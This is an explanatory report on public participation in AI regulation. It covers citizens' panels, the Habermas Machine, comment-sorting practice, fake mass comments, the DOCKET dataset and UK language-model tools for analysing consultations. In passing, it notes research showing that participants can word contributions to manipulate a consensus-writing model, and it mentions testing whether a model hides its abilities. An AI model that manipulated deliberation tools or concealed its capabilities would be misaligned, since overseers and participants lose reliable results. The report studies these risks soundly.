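In the Swiss assembly's questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 40 members asked in their preamble for limits on AI's autonomous decisions, but none of their 20 proposals sets out such a limit. The opening talk, by a professor from the EPFL AI Center, covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, and Swiss initiatives. In one proposal, the members asked for lasting funds for AI research and named EPFL, the university that hosted the assembly, as an example recipient.

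There is no sign of bad faith in this, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people can't easily notice what a briefing has left out. For the forum on AI agents, Stanford had academics and civil society groups check the material for balance, which is better than relying on members' impressions. An organiser could also have half the small groups hear from developers first and the other half from safety researchers first. If the two halves reached different conclusions, the briefing would have influenced members more than the deliberation did.

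### Does anyone have to act on the result?

Panel members who get an excellent briefing learn things that the rest of the public hasn't. Even if the panel mirrors the public well, other people may reasonably ask why they should defer to it. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, calls such deference a "shortcut" and writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many".

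This is a strong objection to letting a panel decide, but a weaker one to letting it advise, because elected politicians can still reject the advice and answer to voters for doing so. Ireland went further and put its assemblies' recommendations on same-sex marriage and abortion to referendums. An Irish parliamentary committee has now asked for an assembly on AI. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* describes the request in the committee's first interim report, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee repeated it in June 2026.

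Most panels have the opposite problem, because nobody has to act on the result. The Belgian panel first met after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and the Council gave the Act its final approval four days before the closing ceremony. The panel's task was to look at the next five years, so its work could still be useful, but it couldn't change the most important text. One of the citizens' requests was to "leave no one behind", which a politician can repeat without committing to much. At the ceremony, a vice-president of the European Commission said that "we should ensure we leave no one behind", according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BEEU final event*.

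Belgium already had a better model. The parliament of its small German-speaking region has a permanent system of citizens' panels and must give reasons when it rejects a recommendation. An AI regulator could promise, before inviting participants, to explain its rejections too.

Company forums are even weaker on this point. In the announcement of the Stanford forum's results, executives from Cohere and Meta praised the exercise but named no product they would change. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design forms of public participation, and recommended looking for alternatives that might come from outside the industry.

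One British exercise reportedly did change a text, although it didn't choose people by lot. In 2025 teachers used a government-commissioned toolkit to hold classroom discussions with more than 1,000 pupils over six weeks. Davies, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, writes that this led to changes in the official standards for generative AI in schools. His organisation was involved, so this isn't an independent assessment. The exercise had an advantage over the Belgian panel because a department was working on a particular document and wanted answers for it. Davies also cites the People's Panel on AI, whose members spent four days following the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and questioning people who had attended. They produced recommendations, but the summit had no procedure for answering them.

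### The Habermas Machine

Panels are slow partly because a facilitator has to find wording that a divided group will accept. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could write such wording, and they published the results in *Science* in 2024. They named the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Each member of a small group wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. A round took about 15 minutes.

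Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. After the critiques, the system gave minority views somewhat more weight than their numbers justified. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. The final one was a "virtual citizens' assembly" with a demographically representative sample, but *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that it consisted of three one-hour sessions without fact-finding or expert testimony. The assembly therefore tested the drafting of a common statement, but not the learning that is supposed to improve panel members' judgement.

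Later work has mostly found problems. Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used data from a 2023 British experiment to show that participants can word their contributions to manipulate a model that writes consensus statements. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That would be a serious drawback for a panel on AI safety, since sceptics would be more likely to stay away. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that every ordinary language model it tested represented minority views less well than others when summarising large numbers of opinions.

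People also disagree about whether these panels should seek consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. A drafter often learns more from a clear account of why a group split than from a statement that everyone can accept.

### Proposals for a global assembly

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development should slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world could help make a slowdown possible. Landemore is a political theorist and Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister.

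Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, so the hunters don't need to be forced to stay, only to be confident that the others will. For AI, they think this takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators whom the laboratories engage, using risk limits that the laboratories set, can't reassure a rival government, but an assembly independent of companies and governments might.

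The argument depends on everyone preferring a mutual slowdown to racing ahead alone. If a government believes that a short lead in AI would bring a lasting military advantage, it will want to race even when it is sure that its rivals have slowed down, and no witness will change that. The assembly's members could judge whether a pace was acceptable, but they would also need inspectors to tell them what the laboratories were doing.

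Representation is also difficult. The Global Citizens' Assembly on climate, linked to the COP30 conference, had 100 members, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. An AI assembly of that size that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The US government could easily dismiss its conclusions. Giving Americans more seats might help politically, but the assembly would then no longer reflect the world's population.

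The Citizens' Track on AI is a more modest plan, a campaign to connect local assemblies to international meetings such as the UN Global Dialogue. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a standing British assembly on AI and society. A national assembly like this is easier to connect to a decision, because a government can promise to reply to it.

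### Which AI safety questions suit a panel

Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident with a new model from 2% to 1%, but delay a medical use that could save 500 lives. Experts can supply these estimates. Whether the delay is worth it, and whether patients should be harmed by it so that everyone else is safer, depends on how people value different harms. Officials have no special expertise in that, and a panel could give them a considered answer. How many deaths should trigger an incident report is a similar question, once someone has explained how much work each report involves.

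A panel is the wrong body to decide how to run a particular evaluation, such as how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task or how to tell whether it is hiding its abilities. These decisions require knowledge of statistics and experience with models, and after four days of briefing, members would just repeat whichever expert they found most convincing.

Panels are also too slow for some questions. The Belgian panel took 137 days from the first invitations to the ceremony, about half the time that the AI Act allowed for the code of practice. A regulator would do best to hold its panel before it writes the draft, while the level of acceptable risk is still undecided, and then invite written comments on the details.

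Experts will often disagree about the 2% as well, and the organisers shouldn't ask the panel to settle that. They can instead give members the range of estimates, say from 0.1% to 10%, and ask at what point in the range they would accept the delay. The regulator can still use the answer if the experts later revise their estimates.

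## Sorting comments, answering them and changing the text

When a comment period closes, officials have a draft with numbered clauses and a set of submissions, most of which don't follow the numbering. In one letter, a commenter may praise a clause, attack two others and spend a page on something the draft doesn't cover. A small team can synthesize a few hundred comments by hand. The manual method is worth understanding even where software does part of the work, because the software follows much the same steps.

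### Six comments on one clause

Suppose an agency has published this draft clause:

- 4(1) A developer must report a serious incident to the agency within 72 hours of the incident.
- 4(2) The report must state the cause.

Six comments arrive:

- A large developer wants the 72 hours to start when it learns of an incident. It attaches a log of its last 20 incidents, and in 14 of them customers took more than three days to tell it. It also asks for seven days instead of 72 hours.
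- A trade association repeats the developer's paragraph about seven days word for word. It adds that nobody knows the cause of an incident so soon, but gives no figures.
- A hospital asks to be able to report incidents itself. Its records show nine AI failures last year, and it told the developer about four.
- A campaign group sends a letter with 3,000 signatures asking for 24 hours, because the public deserves prompt action.
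- A pharmacist sends the same letter with one extra paragraph. A dosing tool gave wrong doses at her hospital two days after it had first failed at another one.
- A university researcher asks whether a near miss, in which nobody was hurt, counts as a serious incident.

The official starts by removing duplicates. Software would probably flag the pharmacist's letter as a copy of the campaign letter, and keeping only one version would then lose the only evidence in the comments that a faulty system can go on causing harm. Comparing the versions and keeping whatever differs is safer. The official also notes that the developer and the trade association sent the same paragraph, so that nobody later mistakes it for two independent opinions.

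Next, the official splits each submission into claims, meaning statements that the agency could answer separately. The six comments contain seven distinct claims. The official places each claim next to the provision it concerns. Five concern 4(1), and the one about causes concerns 4(2). The hospital's request fits neither, because the draft only covers developers. Claims that fit no provision need their own heading, since they may concern something the drafters forgot.

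Three of the claims (seven days, 24 hours, and the tool that kept failing) concern the length of the deadline, so the official groups them as one issue. That leaves five issues. For each one, the official records who raised it and what evidence they gave. The developer and the hospital sent records, the pharmacist described an event that a phone call could confirm, and the trade association and the campaign group gave reasons without evidence.

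Someone with authority over the text then decides, and the agency publishes the result:

| Issue | Raised by | Decision | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the 72 hours start | Developer, with a log | Accepted, with a safeguard against developers that avoid finding out | "within 72 hours of when it knew, or should have known, of the incident" |
| Length of the deadline | Developer and trade association (longer); campaign group and pharmacist (shorter) | 72 hours stays, except where harm may continue | "or within 24 hours if the system may still be causing harm" |
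| Stating the cause | Trade association | Accepted | "The report must state what the developer knows about the cause. A full explanation must follow within 30 days." |
| Reports by hospitals | Hospital, with records | Refused, because the law only covers developers; the agency will take voluntary reports | None |
| Near misses | Researcher | Clarified | "An event that harmed nobody is not a serious incident." |

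The table still needs a sentence or two of reasons for each decision. For the seven-day request, the agency could write that nobody had supplied evidence that reports made within three days are unreliable. The developer would then know what evidence to submit next time, which it couldn't learn from a statement that the agency "carefully considered all views."

One person would need about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks, to sort 400 comments with five claims each at two minutes per claim. Two people should first sort the same 20 comments separately and compare their lists. If they disagree about what the commenters are asking for, the drafters' understanding of the comments would depend on who sorted them. The agency also needs a policy on late submissions. ACUS, the body that advises American agencies on procedure, recommends announcing the policy in advance and applying it consistently.

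### Which comments an American agency must answer

The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that American agencies must respond to significant comments. The appeals court in the *Home Box Office* case explained that a significant comment must make a point that would be relevant to the decision if true and would require a change to the proposal if accepted. The agency need not answer speculation without any factual or policy basis.

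By this test, the agency in the example would have to answer the developer's request about when the 72 hours start. The campaign letter is borderline because it asks for a change but offers little support for it. The researcher only asked a question, so the agency might have no duty to reply, but a one-sentence answer will spare developers from guessing.

Replies to comments vary a lot. Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, describes a minor rule on aircraft whose wing fittings were liable to crack. The aviation regulator wanted owners to replace cracked fittings and install reinforcements, and a commenter suggested repeated inspections as a cheaper solution. The regulator briefly addressed the suggestion, replying that removing the source of a problem protects safety better in the long run than inspecting for it. When another agency set a safety standard for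 babies' bath seats, commenters argued for a ban, saying the convenience wasn't worth the risk of a parent leaving a baby alone. The agency didn't reply to them.

According to Mendelson, agencies in such cases tend to answer technical comments and pass over comments about values, partly because of how judges review rules. Courts have overturned rules when agencies ignored technical objections, but she found no case of a court overturning a rule because an agency had ignored the public's values.

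### Should the number of comments matter?

Most of the comments that agencies pass over arrive in mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets many people to send identical or nearly identical letters. In the example, the agency didn't treat the 3,000 signatures as a reason for a 24-hour deadline. In a statement attached to ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the law professor Richard Pierce argued that the procedure exists to let agencies base rules on evidence. He wrote that the number of comments on each side can't measure public opinion, and that if people believe the number matters, campaigners will send more and more comments until officials can't find the useful ones. The courts also reject deciding by the number of comments. In 1987 an appeals court said that commenters don't "prevail by sheer weight of numbers".

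Mendelson agrees that a comment period isn't a vote. Her argument is that agencies constantly decide questions of value, such as how much risk to health is tolerable, and that officials have no special competence in these. Mass comments are one of the few sources that show what people think of a specific proposal. She thinks they deserve particular attention when:

- there are many of them
- a strong majority takes the same view
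- the law allows the agency to consider the issue
- the comments are coherent and persuasive
- they point in a different direction from the agency's plan

The agency should then investigate further, for instance with a poll, focus groups or a randomly chosen jury, and explain what it decided.

Her best example of an agency failing to do this is the National Park Service, which proposed to allow jet skis in two areas of Assateague, a protected stretch of the American east coast. The agency received about 7,600 comments, of which 7,264 asked for a complete ban and about 170 supported the proposal. It discussed safety, crowding and other technical issues in the final rule, but never engaged with the request for a ban.

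The road safety agency did better in 1997, when it considered letting car dealers install switches to turn off airbags. About 600 members of the public commented, and nearly all wanted switches to be available to anyone. Officials thought people were misjudging the danger. They held focus groups and learned that better information would help. The agency restricted the switches but added a public information campaign to address the fear behind the comments.

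Some officials dismiss form letters because the senders didn't write them. Mendelson makes two fair points in reply. She argues that people put their names to these letters and are unlikely to press "send" on a view they don't hold. She later added, in her own statement to ACUS, that companies pay lawyers to write their comments and nobody doubts that those comments express the companies' views.

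She is less convincing when she defends mass comments against opinion polls by noting that polls involve far fewer people. A random sample of 1,000 can give a better estimate of public opinion than a million people who chose to write in, as the mismatch between the comments and the poll on open AI models suggests.

Pierce goes too far in the other direction when he says that the number of comments can never be a factor. Widespread resistance affects whether a rule will work, and an agency can learn of it in time from a large number of letters. In the early 2000s the US Coast Guard planned zones for live weapons practice on the Great Lakes. It considered the plan justified and low in risk but hadn't seriously asked the public, and it eventually abandoned the zones.

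A large number of signatures is a good reason to look into a question, but not enough to decide it. The agency with 3,000 signatures could ask a citizens' panel how long a reporting delay people would accept. It shouldn't shorten the deadline just because nobody organised a petition for a longer one.

### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC considered repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reports that New York's attorney general found nearly 18 million of them to be fake. One supported the repeal in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier, according to the extract from the attorney general's report in beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021).

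Both sides had inflated their comment counts. According to Pierce, one college student filed 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, while internet providers paid consultants $8.2 million to generate comments against it. Three of the firms behind the industry's comments agreed to pay $4.4 million. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

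An agency could not have learned anything reliable by counting these 22 million comments. Most of the fake ones only stated a position, so an agency looking for arguments and evidence would mainly have lost time, but that loss was serious. Randolph May, who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, told ACUS that the volume of comments often kept the filing system from working properly and made it almost impossible to search for comments with useful information.

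False identities do more damage when a comment's value depends on who wrote it. If the pharmacist in the example doesn't exist, the agency has added a 24-hour deadline because of an accident that never happened. Officials can telephone the few people whose personal experience is about to change the text, even though they can't check 22 million names.

ACUS suggests handling copies, machine-written comments and false names separately. It recommends that agencies group copies with software and encourage joint letters. Agencies may also post only one example of a copied comment online, as long as they still report the total. ACUS recommends that agencies label comments they know are computer-generated. People whose names were misused should be able to have the comment removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline. ACUS deliberately took no position on how much weight agencies should give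 to the number of comments.

This advice dates from 2021. A campaigner can now ask a language model for 10,000 letters that make the same request in different words, and software that looks for shared wording will treat them as 10,000 separate comments. Sorting by claim is a better defence. Requests for 24 hours all go under the same issue, however they are worded, and a letter adds nothing to that issue unless it contains new evidence.

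### What campaigns achieved at the EPA

Balla, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Lost in the Flood?*, studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns on EPA proposals between 2012 and 2016. The median campaign produced 408 submissions, and the average letter was 223 words long, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's summary, *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). The proposals concerned pollution, so the results may not carry over to AI.

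For 21 proposed rules, the researchers compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organisations:

| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged in the EPA's response document | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references to each | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA therefore noticed comment campaigns as reliably as other comments, but discussed them much less. To measure how consistent the final rule was with the requests, the researchers compared the two on five points: who must comply, which substances the rule covers, what outcome it requires, when it applies, and how companies must monitor and report.

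The gap between 26% and 42% doesn't show that the EPA discounts campaigns, because regulated companies may have asked for things that were easier to grant. Most campaigns by supporters of regulation asked for stricter rules, while the companies asked for lighter compliance duties or later deadlines. An agency can move a date without rethinking the rule. Balla and colleagues say that their data don't provide definitive evidence of direct influence. Campaigns may also work by getting the attention of Congress, which a comparison of texts would miss. Still, these results give little reason to expect that 10,000 copies of a letter will change a rule.

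### The DOCKET dataset

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on comments. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments to 44 American federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones, and also used the material to test language models. Most of the comments have nothing to do with AI, and 30.6 million of the total went to the FCC. The FCC comments haven't yet been matched to rules, so the findings about influence come from the other agencies.

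Their method resembles the manual one. Software first grouped nearly identical comments. Language models then split the comments into 13.6 million claims and split the rules into provisions, each stating one duty, permission, ban, condition or exception. For example, a model extracted five claims from a comment by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, on a government programme for detecting insider threats. One claim was that people might be unable to see or correct their own records.

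A search program paired claims with provisions that looked similar, a small trained model discarded the weak matches, and a language model judged the rest. At first, the language model often marked a claim as unrelated to a provision when the claim opposed it. It agreed with matches from an earlier study of the net neutrality comments only 67% of the time. After the researchers added an instruction that a claim opposing a provision still addresses it, agreement rose to 96%. Officials should probably include the same instruction when they ask junior staff to sort comments.

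One of the researchers also checked 104 of the models' labels by hand and accepted 97. This is a weak test, because the checker could see each label before judging it.

Mass campaigns account for a smaller share of comments than the net neutrality case suggests. In a snapshot of 10.8 million comments from the government's main portal, which doesn't include comments to the FCC, 73% had no near-duplicate. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the software used to find duplicates misses reworded copies. The 424 largest groups of near-duplicates, each with at least 1,000 copies, made up a fifth of the comments. The largest campaign, about national monuments, produced about 98,000 copies.

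Comments also concentrate on a few provisions. The researchers could match comments to only about a fifth of the proposed provisions, and half of those had no more than two comments, counting copies as one. Officials can therefore easily synthesize the comments on most provisions by hand and save their effort for the few that draw the most comments.

### What each group argues about

Spangher and colleagues also gave comments a main type of argument. The table leaves out their "other" category.

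| Group | Most common argument | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Economic, 63.0% | Scientific or technical, 14.7% |
| Law firms | Legal, 67.4% | Economic, 12.8% |
| Labour unions | Safety, 38.9% | Economic, 30.4% |
| Expert organisations | Public health, 29.1% | Economic, 25.2% |
| Government bodies | Environmental, 22.8% | Economic, 19.3% |
| Advocacy groups | Environmental, 43.9% | Public health, 10.5% |
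| Individuals | Environmental, 34.8% | Public health, 20.2% |

The environmental shares partly reflect which agencies are in the dataset, and an AI regulator would receive fewer comments about the environment. But the groups also argue differently about the same rule. Safety makes up 2% of industry's arguments and 39% of the unions'. An agency that hears mostly from companies and law firms will therefore learn a lot about costs and legal authority but little about accidents, even if every comment is accurate.

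This is a practical reason to record who raised each issue. If nobody has made a safety argument about a safety rule, the people who would have made one probably didn't respond. Individuals shouldn't be dismissed as uninformed either, since nearly one in ten of their comments was technical.

### How often comments change the text

Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, agreed in part with 11% and disagreed with 35%, according to Spangher and colleagues. For most of the others, they only acknowledged the comment or their position was unclear. The researchers could link only about 18% of comments to a reply, so the 25% is not a rate of agreement with all the comments agencies receive.

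To see whether comments affected the wording, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a comment and a provision in a final rule on the same matter. In 800 pairs the agency had modified the provision since the proposal, and in 200 it had added a new one. A language model then judged how the text related to the comment:

| | Modified provisions | Added provisions |
|---|---|---|
| The rule uses the comment's wording | 10.8% | 26% |
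| The rule meets the concern in the agency's own words | 11.8% | 32% |

The remaining comments only shared a topic with the provision, or had asked for something that the agency rejected.

These percentages cover only comments matched to text that changed, so they are not overall success rates. Suppose 100 people comment on a rule, 80 of them on clauses that the agency leaves alone and 20 on clauses that it modifies. If the agency uses the wording of 10.8% of those 20, about two of the 100 commenters see their words in the rule. In the full dataset, unchanged provisions outnumber modified ones by more than six to one. The sample also omits commenters who persuaded an agency to delete a provision, because a deletion leaves no final text to match. The overall success rate could be well below 10.8%, but these figures are not enough to calculate it.

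Shared wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change either. One of the researchers' strongest candidates for a comment that influenced a rule concerns a proposed area of restricted airspace. A commenter wrote that a temporary restriction would be more suitable because the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule limits use to 36 days a year, but the commenter was apparently describing the government's own plan, and wanted a different kind of restriction.

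A rule on wheelchairs on aircraft is a more convincing case. The Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when staff had loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. A commenter said passengers instead need to know if their wheelchair is not on board. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether their wheelchair is in the hold. But other people may have made the same point in a meeting.

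The invented reporting clause has the same problem. Anyone comparing the draft with the final text would find "24 hours" in the campaign letter and attribute the change to the 3,000 signatures. But the agency made the change because of the pharmacist's account, and readers could learn that only from the agency's published reasons.

Those reasons seem informative. When agencies said they agreed with a comment, its wording appeared in the rule 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when they disagreed. This doesn't rule out other causes, but it makes coincidence unlikely and suggests that outsiders can usually believe an agency that says it accepted a point.

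The check on these labels is less reassuring. A person confirmed 80% of 51 cases in which the model had found a commenter's wording in the rule, but also found shared wording in most of the 19 cases that the model had classified differently. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't overstate uptake, but this person saw the shared words highlighted, which may lead anyone to find uptake almost everywhere.

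### Clarifications succeed more often than policy changes

How much a change matters is a separate question, and Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, gives some idea of the answer. He took 12 American rules with an economic impact of at least $100 million each and listed 708 issues that commenters had raised. None of the rules was about AI. The agencies made changes on 42% of the issues, but the rate depended on the request:

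| Type of comment | Agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 54% |
| Request for a substantive change | 38% |
| Economic argument | 29% |
| Legal argument | 14% |

The categories overlap, since a legal argument can support a substantive request. Whether one commenter or several raised an issue did not affect the outcome, although agencies wrote longer replies when several did. This fits the view that comments are evidence, at least for rules of this size.

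Clarifications require little of an agency, so the 54% isn't surprising. They may still be valuable. If developers can't tell whether near misses count, some will report hundreds and others none, and a sentence that settles the question could improve the data more than moving the deadline by a day.

Legal arguments received the longest replies and the fewest concessions, probably because officials write those replies with a later lawsuit in mind. Two-thirds of law firms' comments in DOCKET make mainly legal points, but even a legal comment that wins no concession can help prepare a court case. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) looked at lawsuits against American financial regulators and found that nearly all had begun with a comment threatening legal action.

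Such threats were rare overall. Libgober and Rashin read 300 comments by companies and interest groups on 30 financial rules, and 80% contained only information, with no warning about courts or Congress. Richer organisations were no more likely to make threats than poorer ones. Commenters in this field apparently expect facts and arguments to work better than threats, although financial regulation may be unusual.

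Even the 38% for substantive changes could overstate how much agencies respond to comments. Shapiro notes that an agency may propose more than it wants so that it can retreat later and look responsive. An AI regulator that had always wanted 72 hours could propose 24, wait for the companies to object, and then move to 72 as an apparent concession. Anyone comparing the proposed and final texts would count this as a success for the companies, although their comments had changed nothing. The tactic is hard to detect from outside, but it becomes more awkward if the agency explained in its proposal why it chose 24 hours, because it then has to say what was wrong with that explanation.

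### Response documents

The EPA publishes a separate response document with many of its rules. Point-by-point replies are useful even when the agency refuses a request, because commenters can dispute its reasons in court or in the next consultation. For example, petitioners asked the EPA to move the legal responsibility for meeting renewable fuel targets away from refiners and importers, and some commenters wanted to give it to the companies that hold fuel at distribution terminals. According to a summary of the EPA's response by Spangher and colleagues, the agency refused because the petitioners hadn't shown that the change would improve the programme, and because the law names refineries, importers and blenders.

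Governments have produced fewer documents of this kind about AI. Of those discussed earlier, Australia's interim response links several requests to decisions, while the American report on open models only cites commenters in its notes.

The difference matters most to someone who wants to know what happened to a particular request. A person who had asked the American agency for a certain restriction on open models would have to search the notes for their name, read the passage that note supports, and infer from the recommendations whether the agency had rejected the idea or never considered it. The American report is the more thorough analysis, and the agency may have used the comments just as well, but readers can't check whether it did.

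Neither document compares old wording with new, because neither consultation started from a draft rule. A regulator with a draft clause can include that comparison with little extra work. If its staff recorded the issue, the commenters, the evidence and the decision while sorting comments, they already have most of a response document. They still need to remove confidential details and add the reasons for each decision. They should also keep the rejected suggestions in, because disappointed commenters will look for them.

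## Using language models to read or simulate public comments

At the rate assumed for the 400 comments on the reporting rule, one official would need about five years to sort 50,000. Governments have therefore begun to use language models for part of the work. A model can sort and summarise the comments that people send, help people write them, or produce comments in place of people. Good results in one use are weak evidence that a model will do well in another. For example, a model that files a pharmacist's letter under the right heading may be unable to predict what a pharmacist would have written.

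### How Consult sorts comments

The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, built a tool called Consult. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a government page about the tool, around 500 public consultations take place each year, and analysing them costs an estimated £20 million.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a process for sorting consultation answers by theme. Software looks for recurring themes in all the available answers to a question and drafts a long list. The officials responsible for the policy then merge, reword, add or delete themes until they have a list they can use. A language model reads each answer and assigns it every theme that fits. Officials check these assignments on a screen that shows the answer beside tick boxes, and correct the ones they disagree with. A dashboard then counts the answers under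 each theme and lets officials open the original answers.

The model sorts comments into a fixed list of themes, unlike an official who sorts by hand. If a comment raises a theme that isn't on the list, the model has no category for it.

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, used the AI tool Consult on more than 50,000 responses. Consult grouped them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). The £240 doesn't include the experts' time. If 22 hours was their total working time, the experts can't have read every response. Officials in another consultation took a median of 23 seconds to check one answer, and at that speed 22 hours is enough for about 3,400 answers, or 7% of the total.

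The British government also reported that Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* explains that the 83% counts cases where Consult agreed with at least one of the two teams, which is an easier test. If a tool's disagreements with the two teams were unrelated, it could match each team only 60% of the time and still match at least one 84% of the time.

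### Precision and recall

The more detailed evaluations measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the themes a tool assigned that a human reviewer agrees with. Recall is the share of the themes the reviewer found that the tool also found. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), combines the two into one number between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low.

Suppose a tool sorts three of the comments on the invented reporting clause:

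| Comment | Themes a reviewer finds | Themes the tool finds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Start of the deadline; seven days | Start of the deadline; seven days; stating the cause | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Campaign letter | 24 hours | 24 hours | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pharmacist | 24 hours; harm may continue | 24 hours | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

The average F1 is 0.82, which would count as good in the official evaluations. But the tool lost the pharmacist's evidence of continuing harm, which is why the agency changed the clause. A single mistake like this lowers the average less when there are more comments. If the tool sorted 399 other comments perfectly and made only this mistake, it would score above 0.999.

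The evaluators consider the ranking of themes by frequency more important than exact counts, and they also found that the tool's errors seldom changed it. Ranking may be a reasonable test for a government that wants to know which complaints are most common, but it is the wrong test for a safety rule, because an argument that only one person makes can be decisive. The benefits evaluation even left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question, a cutoff that would exclude a point made by only one pharmacist among 400 commenters (0.25%).

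### What the evaluations found

The table gives the average F1 scores for assigning themes. The Department for Transport built a similar system, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body.

| Tool and test | Sample | Average F1 | Did reviewers see the tool's answers first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | Six questions, six reviewers | 0.76 | Yes |
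| Consult, UK consultation on disability benefits | 70,738 answers | 0.82 | Yes |
| CAT, blind test | 9,100 responses to 11 questions | 0.75 | No |
| CAT, live pilots | 720 responses to seven questions | 0.93 | Yes |

The last column matters because people tend to accept an answer that is already on the screen. CAT scored 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 when reviewers started from its answers. That tendency probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the two tests used different data and crowdworkers helped prepare some of the human answers for the blind test. Still, 0.75 is the safer figure for planning.

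In the benefits consultation, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers. Consult scored 0.82, while two reviewers who checked the same answers scored 0.71 against each other, so the Incubator concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process. The comparison favours the tool because the reviewers' score comes from an early phase, while Consult's comes from a later one, after experts had given more feedback on the themes.

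One set of results suggests how much such changes can affect scores. On answers collected through a campaign website, Consult first scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase it scored 0.86. The model is unlikely to have improved that much, so the themes or the way reviewers applied them had probably changed.

The Incubator did make two useful extra checks. It found no meaningful difference in accuracy between respondents with and without a disability. It also tested 200 answers per question after the deadline, because officials had drawn up the themes while the consultation was still open, and the score held up at 0.85. Any agency that draws up themes early should do the same, since so many comments arrive in the last days.

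### How a new argument gets lost

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), the Scottish evaluation, contains the most worrying result for anyone consulting on safety. Both the tool, Consult, and the reviewers could mark an answer as "Other" if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list. Consult used this label 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", Consult had marked the answer as giving no reason.

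Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes or answers that only sounded negative. Reviewers also said later that most of the missing themes had been on the tool's original long list, and that the tool dropped them when it shortened the list. Keeping a longer list would therefore help.

CAT's evaluators separately measured how well the tool found themes. In the blind test, it found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, a recall of 75%. Recall on individual questions ranged from 57% to 85%. About half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human lists. These could be points that people had missed, points they thought too minor to list, or themes the tool made up.

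CAT also searches for rare themes that might matter for policy, which its designers call "golden insights". In live use it found 90% of those on the final list, but officials made that list by correcting the tool's suggestions and reading a random sample of responses. If one person in 10,000 had made a vital point and the tool missed it, an official who read 200 responses would have had a 2% chance of seeing it. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how many rare arguments the tool misses.

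An agency can measure how often the tool leaves out arguments that only one person makes. Before the actual run, it could add 20 invented comments to a test copy of the data, each making a unique argument, and count how many of those arguments reach the summary. Officials should also read every answer that the tool marks as giving no reason. The Scottish consultation had 1,086 such answers, which would take about seven hours to read at 23 seconds each.

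Publishing the assigned themes beside each comment would add another check. The pharmacist could look up her letter, see that the tool had recorded only "24 hours", and tell the agency what was missing.

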